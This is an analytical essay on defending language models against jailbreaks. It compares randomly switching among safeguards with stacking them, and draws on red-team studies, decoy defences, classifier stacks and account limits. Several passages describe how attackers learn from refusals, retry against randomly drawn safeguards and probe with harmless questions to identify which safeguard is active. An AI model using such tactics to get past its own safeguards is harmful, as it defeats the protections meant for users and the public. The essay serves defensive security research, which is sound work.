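An attacker can reuse what it has learned only if an attack on one safeguard works on another. Bayoumi and colleagues report two figures relevant to this, though neither measures it directly.

The first comparison is between two input defences on Qwen, spotlighting and the self-reminder. Spotlighting wraps the user's message in markers and tells the model to treat the marked text as data. The self-reminder adds a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. The attacker defeated the self-reminder on 73% of the behaviours where it also defeated spotlighting.

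The published rates imply that the self-reminder failed on about 124 of the 170 behaviours where spotlighting had failed, or 73%, and on about 57 of the other 130, or 44%. Its failure rate across all the behaviours was 60.3%. The two defences therefore tend to fail on the same behaviours, though the 73% overlap is less striking given how often the self-reminder failed overall. The attacker also wrote new prompts for each defence, so the overlap doesn't show that the same prompt beat both. Some behaviours may be easier to get out of Qwen, whichever input defence is in place.

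Bayoumi and colleagues replayed the individual prompts that had defeated a defended Qwen against Llama behind the same defence, and only 7% succeeded. Prepared benchmark prompts succeeded against Llama at rates of 4% to 8% under those defences, so prompts tailored to Qwen did no better there than prompts not tailored to any model.

This is encouraging for a provider that could switch among different models, but it is weaker evidence about switching safeguards on one model, because the replay used a different model with the same defence. Vörös changed the system prompt on the same model, and about half of the jailbreaks still worked. The 7% may also understate carry-over because each prompt was replayed only once. Replies involve chance, so a prompt that succeeded once in ten attempts could fail on a second try even against Qwen. Measuring carry-over between safeguards would require replaying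 each successful prompt several times against the safeguard it beat and against the others, all on the same model.

### Refusals that explain themselves

How much an attacker learns from a refusal depends on what the provider includes in it. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied this for agents that use tools on someone's behalf. When a safeguard blocks one of the agent's actions, it sends the agent a message, which an attacker who has tampered with the agent's inputs may also read.

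In one example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment based on a landlord's notice, which an attacker has altered to send the money to a different account. If the safeguard blocks the payment without explanation, the agent also gives up on the legitimate change. A more helpful message explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, but this shows the attacker what to forge. A safer message says that the user authorized a change to the amount, not to the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the message doesn't reveal a condition the attacker could try to satisfy.

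Man and colleagues compared three kinds of message against an attacker that reads every one. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time with silent refusals and 39.3% with explanations that followed handwritten rules. With messages that the system had learned to write by practising against an attacker, the rate was 31.1%, close to that for silent refusals, and the agent completed 9.8 percentage points more of its legitimate tasks under attack.

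The nine-point rise from handwritten explanations shows that the text of a refusal can help an attacker. This is consistent with the hidden-reply result, because an explanation of a specific rule contains far more information than "I can't help with that", and someone attacking an agent can often use it immediately. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also reports evidence from commercial systems that someone can closely copy a filter's policy using only its answers.

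If a provider switches safeguards at random, two refusals might cite different rules, which could confuse an attacker but would also confuse honest users. The provider would probably do better to use one plain refusal for all the safeguards, so that the wording doesn't reveal which one is in force.

### Replies that pretend to be successful jailbreaks

A defender can also send false information. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes ProAct, which answers a suspected attacker with a decoy that looks harmful but isn't. An automated attack that classifies the decoy as a success stops searching.

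ProAct acts only after the model has refused. One language model detects the refusal and summarizes the topic. A second writes the decoy from the summary without seeing the original request, which lowers the risk that it will produce something harmful by accident. A third checks whether the decoy looks convincing. If it doesn't, the second model revises it, up to a limited number of tries.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct with six models, four attacks and four sets of harmful requests. The next table gives the success rates of two of the attacks, PAIR and X-Teaming, on the HarmBench set. PAIR revises a single prompt, while X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to spread an attack over a conversation.

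| Model | PAIR, ordinary refusals | PAIR, decoys | X-Teaming, ordinary refusals | X-Teaming, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 3% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46% | 4% | 99% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 1% | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1% | 0% | 54% | 29% |

Decoys eliminated nearly all of PAIR's successes but often left X-Teaming with more than half of its successes. ProAct sends a decoy only when the model refuses, and X-Teaming likely kept more of its successes because a conversation can approach a harmful topic gradually without prompting a refusal.

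Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals guide attackers towards better prompts. They point to 100 successful PAIR attacks on an input filter, of which 12% had succeeded by the first step, 26% by the second, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and all by the fifth. The final 100% is uninformative because the sample includes only attacks that succeeded. If each step had the same small chance of success, about 40% of the successes would have come in the last two steps, but 64% did, so later prompts seem to have been stronger. However, there was no comparison with an attacker who couldn't see the refusals. The attacks might have improved just as much by trying something different each time, as they largely did in Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment.

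The success of decoys doesn't settle that question either. On one set of requests, Zhao and colleagues attribute an average of 69% of successful defences to attacks that stopped early because a decoy had fooled the attacker. Those attackers failed because they left attempts unused. A decoy therefore works mainly by preventing retries, which produced most of the gain in the hidden-reply experiment.

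An attacker who knew about the decoys could keep going after an apparent success and check the replies later. Bayoumi and colleagues' hidden-reply attacker defeated 41 behaviours under the layered defence without using the replies, though it did have a classifier to tell it when to stop. Against decoys, an attacker would need a similarly reliable check. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the decoys scored 4.80 out of 5 for compliance with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 4.52 with GPT-5, but neither judge was checking for decoys. An attacker who asked for a working computer program could just run it, but checking instructions for making a weapon might be slow, expensive or dangerous, so decoys could be more useful there.

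Decoy replies might also harm honest users. Zhao and colleagues found no loss on a standard instruction-following test, but that test contains few requests that a model would refuse. A user whose harmless question was wrongly flagged would get a decoy that looks like harmful advice, which is worse than a refusal.

### Decoys that waste an attacker's time

Some designs try to keep the attacker busy. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four cooperating language-model agents. One gives slow, ambiguous answers to suspicious requests, another offers vague suggestions that seem useful, a third looks for patterns in the conversation and a fourth coordinates the rest. On GPT-4 and three other models, attack success rates fell by an average of 68.77% relative to earlier defences. Attackers' resource use rose by 149.16%.

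The HoneyTrap paper reports that its defense remained effective against an attacker designed to adapt to it, mainly by making successful attacks take more time and resources. That protects against attackers with limited resources. An automated attacker mostly needs more computing time, but the defender does too. ProAct, for example, uses about 1,476 extra input tokens (fragments of words) and 814 extra output tokens for each malicious request.

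A decoy also has to look valuable without being useful. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) describes a system that uses decoys to get an attacker to reveal more of their intentions, so that it can be more certain it is under attack. Each decoy is scored on how attractive it would be to an attacker and on whether it contains dangerous information that anyone could act on. These aims conflict because the easiest way to make a decoy convincing is to include true information.

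### Fake transmissions in radio

Radio engineers have used decoys against jammers for the same reason. A reactive jammer listens for a signal and attacks the channel where it finds one, so a sender can draw it away with a decoy signal. *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks* (Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues, 2021) simulates a jammer that senses every channel and attacks the strongest signal. The users sacrifice one channel by sending a strong signal on it, and send their data on the others at lower power.

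The trick works as long as the signal on the sacrificed channel reaches the jammer with more power than any real signal. The users don't know how strongly each of their signals reaches the jammer, so they learn by trial and error which channel to sacrifice and how much power to use on it. With one user and three channels, the receiver still got more than half the signal power it could have had with no jammer, and the share rose with more users and channels. The users also avoided the delay and extra energy use of hopping.

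*DeepFake* (Van Huynh, Hoang and colleagues, 2020) describes a transmitter that benefits from being jammed. It sends a fake signal and waits for the jammer to respond, then either stores energy from the jamming or reflects the jammer's signal in a pattern that carries data.

Both designs rely on the jammer reacting in a known way. A jammer that suspected a decoy could attack the second-strongest signal instead, and the users would have to become unpredictable again. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that models the use of fake time slots as a game between a user and an intelligent reactive jammer, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

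A decoy helps a radio more than it helps a language-model provider because a jammer can't get a wasted slot back. If decoys draw a jammer away in 80 slots out of 100, it can hit real data in at most 20, and the messages sent in the other 80 have already got through. A jailbreaker who wastes four out of five attempts on decoys can make five times as many attempts. To keep the benefit, the provider would have to limit the number of attempts or make the decoys so hard to check that the attacker can't tell which answer is real.

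## Switching among five safeguards compared with running several at once

The cases so far vary widely in how well they meet the four conditions behind the radio result. They also differ in whether the attacker could learn, and any real test of switching requires an attacker who can.

| Case | Independent draws | One attack beats several options | Equally good options | One success is enough | Attacker could learn |
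|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio that hops uniformly | Yes | No, by assumption | Yes, by assumption | No | Yes |
| Wi-Fi access point against FOLPETTI | No, it stays until packets fail | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Memory address redrawn after every crash | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only that a guess missed |
| Image classifier drawn for each picture | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | Yes, for each picture | Yes, and knew every network |
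| FlexLLM's prompts and decoding settings | Yes | Not measured | No | Yes | No |
| Separators drawn from a list of 84 | Yes | Sometimes | Roughly | Yes | No |

The methods in the last two rows are closest to the proposal, but their published tests used attacks prepared in advance. Worked examples can show how much a provider would gain if the conditions held, and how quickly the gain shrinks when one condition fails, but they can't replace a test against an attacker who learns.

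### Five safeguards and five jailbreaks

Suppose a provider has five safeguards and an attacker has five jailbreaks. Each jailbreak beats a different safeguard and fails against the other four. This lack of transfer is the best case for switching.

If the provider randomly picks one of the five safeguards for each request, each jailbreak has a 20% chance of working, whether the attacker repeats one or rotates through all five. The attacker has a 49% chance of at least one success within three attempts and an 89% chance within ten, the same as when guessing a memory address that is redrawn among five locations for each attempt.

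Running all five safeguards at once blocks every one of these jailbreaks, no matter how often the attacker tries, because each jailbreak fails against four of the five.

The stack wrongly refuses more harmless requests than switching does. If each safeguard wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, a harmless request passes all five with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The stack therefore refuses 9.6% of harmless requests, while switching refuses 2%. Switching also needs a fifth of the checking, since it runs one safeguard per request.

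This comparison is a little unfair to switching, because the stack also refuses more harmless requests. To keep the stack's total false refusals at 2%, the provider would have to loosen each safeguard until it refused only about 0.4% of harmless requests, and looser safeguards miss more jailbreaks. But a jailbreak would still have to beat all five at once.

At the same settings, a stack of safeguards is never easier to beat than one safeguard drawn from it at random. An attack's chance of passing the whole stack can't be higher than its chance of passing the safeguard that is best at stopping it. Its success rate against a random draw is an average over all the safeguards, so it can't be lower than its chance against the best one. Switching therefore has an advantage only if it reduces false refusals or computation, or if the provider can't combine the safeguards. For example, five system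 prompts might contradict one another if merged, and running the model once under each would take five times the computation.

A provider can also run a few of the five safeguards, chosen at random. A jailbreak that beats three of the five gets past a single random safeguard 60% of the time. It gets past a random pair only if it beats both, which has a probability of 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%.

| Safeguards run on each request | Success if jailbreak beats one | Success if it beats three | Success if it beats four | Success if it beats all five | Harmless requests refused |
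|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 60% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 40% | 100% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.6% |

Going from one safeguard to two looks like the best tradeoff in the table. It stops all the jailbreaks that beat only one safeguard and raises the false refusal rate by two percentage points. Retries remain a problem, though, because a jailbreak that works 30% of the time still has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

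### Safeguards with different weaknesses

Real safeguards rarely fail in such a simple pattern. Suppose a provider has two safeguards and the attacker knows two jailbreaks. Jailbreak A gets past safeguard 1 on 90% of attempts and safeguard 2 on 10%. Jailbreak B gets past safeguard 1 on 20% of attempts and safeguard 2 on 60%.

If the provider always uses safeguard 1, the attacker chooses A and succeeds 90% of the time. If it always uses safeguard 2, the attacker chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time, so safeguard 2 is the better fixed choice. Now let the provider use safeguard 1 with probability *p*:

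- A succeeds at a rate of 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*
- B succeeds at a rate of 0.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.4*p*

As in Pick-a-Hand, the provider does best when both jailbreaks succeed equally often. This happens at *p* = 5/12, where each succeeds about 43% of the time. The attacker can guarantee the same rate by using A for a third of attempts and B for the rest. Switching cuts the attacker's best rate from 60% to 43%, even though safeguard 1 is much weaker than the other safeguard when used alone.

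Then the attacker finds jailbreak C, which passes either safeguard half the time.

| Jailbreak | Safeguard 1 alone | Safeguard 2 alone | Random draw, *p* = 5/12 | Both, independent misses | Both, most overlap possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 43% | 9% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 43% | 12% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

C raises the attacker's best rate to 50%, and the provider can't lower it by changing the odds, because C works equally well against both safeguards. A provider that looked only for the most effective jailbreak against each safeguard would overlook C, since A is better against the first and B against the second. If C passed each safeguard 60% of the time, switching would be no better than using safeguard 2 for every request.

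Running both safeguards keeps A and B at or below 20%, however much the safeguards' misses overlap. It limits C to 25% if the misses are independent. But if both safeguards always miss C on the same attempts, the second gives no extra protection against it.

### What random draws hide

If the safeguard is drawn independently for each request, an attacker can't predict which one will handle the next request, but can still learn how to beat a particular safeguard or find wording that beats all of them.

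By sending the same wording repeatedly, an attacker can estimate how many of the five safeguards it beats. A wording that beats one will work about 20% of the time, and one that beats two will work about 40% of the time, so the attacker can keep the better wording and try to improve it. The random draws slow this down. Telling a 20% success rate from a 40% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 80 attempts with each wording, whereas a few replies might be enough against a fixed safeguard. But by then even the weaker wording has produced about 16 answers, so the delay protects the provider only if the attacker needs many more than that.

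An attacker who learns from each attempt gets less feedback from five safeguards running at once than from random switching among them. Suppose one wording in 100 beats any given safeguard, and half of the wordings that beat one also beat the next, and so on through all five. An attacker trying wordings blindly needs 100 attempts on average against a randomly chosen safeguard and 1,600 against all five together. A wording that beats four of the five still fails, and the attacker gets no sign of progress from it.

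This holds only if every refusal looks the same. If attackers can tell which safeguard blocked a request, they can work on one safeguard at a time, just as PaX's secrets were easier to guess separately than together. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the user is notified and a less capable model handles the request instead. The notice is fairer to honest users, but it also lets an attacker distinguish the classifier's decision from the model's own refusal.

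### The cost of real stacks

The 9.6% in the example comes from an assumed 2% per safeguard, and commercial classifiers can do far better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised refusals on a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both increases by not running every check on every request.

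Their final design starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe monitors all traffic and sends the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total in a month of real use, to a separate classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. A high probe score triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying users.

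The table compares this design with earlier ones. Hired testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, and a jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
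| One classifier that sees request and reply together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are very large, though some came from newer and more efficient classifiers. The evidence on security is weaker. If testers had found high-risk jailbreaks at the same rate as for the system in the third row, they would have found one or two in 198,000 attempts, so finding one doesn't show that the final system is stronger. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third-row system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

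Unlike a full stack, a design like this lets an attack avoid the second check by keeping the probe's score low. If the provider in the five-safeguard example ran one safeguard on every request and the other four on only 5.5% of them, it would average 1.22 checks per request, not much more than switching needs. But the first safeguard would have to be sensitive enough to respond at least slightly to almost every attack.

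Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether combining checks helps when the refusal rate is held fixed. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, then compared the systems on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak attempts. The probe and a small classifier together let through fewer attacks than either alone. Combining two classifiers of different sizes helped much less, because their scores tended to rise and fall together. (They chose the weights for combining scores on the same data they used for the test, although equal weights did almost as well.) The different weaknesses that would make switching between checks worthwhile therefore also make combining them more effective.

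Safeguards also add delay. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) found that a check took from 0.04 seconds to almost 9 seconds, depending on the product. Language models that reasoned step by step were the slowest. In their tests on attacks, five of the quicker products took 0.04, 0.07, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.69 seconds. Running those five one after another would take about 1.3 seconds. Running them in parallel would take 0.69 seconds, the time of the slowest, and picking one at random would take 0.26 seconds on average. A parallel stack can therefore use five times the computation of a random draw without making users wait five times as long.

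The same tests show how hard it would be to find five equally good safeguards. On a set of advanced jailbreaks, Microsoft's Azure filter scored 0.08 out of 1 and Amazon's Bedrock scored 0.99. A provider that drew between them with equal odds would send half of those attacks to a filter that caught hardly any. On very long prompts, though, Azure did much better than OpenAI's moderation service, which had been far ahead of it on the advanced jailbreaks. (Kuamr and colleagues work for a company that sells guardrails, and its own products came out well.)

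Stacking may also make the attacker's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks that split up a request and disguise the reply lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Under random switching, an attacker can use the lightest disguise that beats one safeguard and retry until that safeguard is drawn. Beating a whole stack may require a heavier disguise that reduces accuracy more.

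### Drawing for each request, session or account

An attacker who wants one answer poses a different problem from one who wants months of help. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concentrates on someone building a weapon with the model's guidance. Anthropic expects that person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a small amount of help is enough. Losses add up over attempts for an attacker who needs dozens of answers, as they do for a radio.

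The provider's choice of when to draw a safeguard affects these attackers differently. Suppose the provider closes an account at its third refusal, and each jailbreak still beats only one of the five safeguards.

| When the provider draws | Chance of an answer with a jailbreak for one safeguard | Chance with a jailbreak for each safeguard | After the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each request | 49% | 49% | Each attempt works 20% of the time |
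| For each session | 49% | 60% | Every attempt works until the session ends |
| For each account | 20% | 60% | Every attempt works from that account |

If the system picks a safeguard at random for each request, an attacker with one jailbreak gets only 0.75 answers per account on average before the third refusal, and would use up about 40 accounts to get 30 answers. If the system picks a safeguard once for each account, the same attacker has to try five accounts on average, and the one that works can supply all 30 answers without a refusal.

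The ranking reverses when an attacker has only one jailbreak and needs only one answer. It also reversed when an attacker kept sending the same altered picture to a randomized image classifier.

Drawing a safeguard for each session combines the disadvantages of the other two options. The attacker can start a new session after an unfavourable draw and stay in the session after a favourable one. A provider that wants the draw to last should tie it to something the attacker can't change as easily as a session.

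Keeping the same randomly drawn safeguard for several requests also gives the attacker time to work out which one is in use. Identifying one of five equally likely safeguards takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. If each reply reveals at most half a bit, the attacker needs at least five replies to be certain. If the safeguard is redrawn for each request, the attacker gets this information too late to use it.

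The attacker can collect those replies with harmless questions, because safeguards that wrongly refuse different ones can be identified by their refusals. If each safeguard always treated the same question the same way, three well-chosen harmless questions could tell five safeguards apart, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to eight possibilities. This probing would look much like ordinary use.

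None of these choices matters against a jailbreak that beats all five safeguards. It works on the first attempt and leaves no refusals behind.

### Limits on attempts

The limit of three refusals in the example would be unworkable at a 2% false-refusal rate. An honest user would reach the third refusal after 150 requests on average, and after only 31 with the five-safeguard stack. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, the user would reach it after 6,000 requests on average. A provider therefore needs either very few false refusals or a stricter standard of evidence for closing an account than for refusing a request.

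OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for companies that build products on its models, describes a classifier that rates the risk of each request. If a company's requests are repeatedly rated high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and warns the company. It cuts off the company's access if those requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. An automated attacker sending one request a minute could make about 10,000 attempts in that time, so this measure can't limit retries.

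OpenAI can act against individual users more quickly. A company can attach an identifier to each of its users, and OpenAI blocks the identifier when it is highly confident of a violation. When it is less sure, it can hold back a reply while it runs more checks. But the identifiers are optional, and OpenAI warns companies that blocking works only if they stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

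Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for violations of all kinds, not only jailbreaks. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These figures don't include how many banned users came back under other names, which is what matters for an attacker who needs 40 accounts.

Banning users also doesn't take back answers they have already received. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, describes users who received step-by-step instructions before OpenAI suspended their accounts. Limiting attempts restricts how much an attacker gets over time, but it doesn't stop a jailbreak that works on the first try.

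### Monitoring across attempts

Switching could make an attack easier to notice. A jailbreak that works one time in five produces four refusals for every answer, so an attacker who collects 30 answers leaves about 120 refusals in the provider's records. An attacker facing a single fixed safeguard might leave no further refusals after finding a jailbreak that works.

That trail is useful only if the provider looks for it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyze what users write and how they behave, and lists attempts to get around safeguards among the uses OpenAI may prohibit. A series of failed jailbreaks can therefore count against an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* likewise says that investigating patterns of violations can lead to action against the whole account. Anthropic can also add instructions to Claude's system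 prompt when a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, so this extra safeguard applies only when there is some reason for it.

Monitoring after the fact can use slower and better classifiers, because nobody is waiting for a reply. In its safeguards report, Anthropic describes using such classifiers to find jailbreaks that got past the real-time checks. It also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for new ones.

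Each of these methods can catch some attacks that the others miss. A jailbreak that beats every safeguard triggers no refusals, but a better classifier may later recognize the harmful answers, and someone may sell or report the jailbreak. An attacker who keeps the jailbreak private and needs only one answer could still go undetected.

### NIST's argument against fixed guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If the proof is correct, it would apply to five safeguards whether the provider switched among them or ran them together, because the set is finite either way.

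The proof comes from a NIST scientist, Apostol Vassilev, and builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic always leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a later version that concerns the length of computer programs:

1. Take the infinite set of prompts that a policy blocks, and choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt, so for some blocked prompts it is true that no program that short can print them.
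2. Suppose a checker could verify this for one such prompt. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found a verified case, and print that prompt.
3. The search program has a fixed length apart from the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n*.
4. A program shorter than *n* would then have printed a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

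The reasoning shows that a checker will miss some truths about program lengths, but not that it will fail to recognize a harmful request. The prompts in the proof come from the set that the policy already blocks, so none of them is a jailbreak. A system that refused every request would also have finite guardrails and no jailbreaks, so a valid proof of the claim would have to require the system to stay useful.

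The practical conclusion is still plausible on other grounds. Adaptive attackers have beaten most of the published defences they targeted, and Anthropic also considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But neither the proof nor this experience shows how hard the next jailbreak will be to find. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding jailbreaks, and that prompts that beat an old policy may fail against an updated one.

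NIST therefore recommends that providers search constantly for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails against what they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make each new jailbreak cost more than attackers can afford. Switching among a fixed set of safeguards does this only to a limited extent. It can force an attacker to make several attempts per answer, but a jailbreak, once found, remains useful for as long as the safeguard it beats stays in the set.

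### Safeguards updated from observed attacks

An update can remove that value. In its 2025 report, Anthropic tested how well new training data protects a classifier against later attacks. It took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its classifiers and divided them by date. A language model wrote variations on the earlier prompts, and Anthropic trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

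Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, although putting the new classifier into service could take days. The update also raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The test shows that one update covers many variations on known methods, but the later attacks came from people working against the old system, so it is unclear how long the new classifier would remain effective once attackers started studying it.

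Anthropic had to make such an update under pressure in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the model returned on July 1. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

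Updates can also reduce false refusals. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. In August, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a classifier retrained on more detailed rules cut these diversions by about 85%. When a safeguard wrongly flags a request, diverting it also does less harm than refusing it, because an honest user still gets an answer. A provider that can divert requests can therefore run a stricter stack.

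Some research systems update themselves. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* describes one that writes a new rule when a language model acting as a judge decides that an attack has succeeded. The rule describes the attack's method, such as nested role-play, but leaves out the harmful topic, so it can also stop the same method when an attacker uses it for something else. Later requests that seem to use the method trigger the rule. But the system writes each rule only after an attack has worked, so the first attacker to use a new method still gets an answer.

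A provider could both update its safeguards and switch among them. Each update would then take more work, because a jailbreak that beats three of the five safeguards requires three repairs and three evaluations. The provider would also have to stop using old versions, because if it put a retired safeguard back into the set for variety, every jailbreak that used to beat that safeguard would work again whenever the draw selected it.
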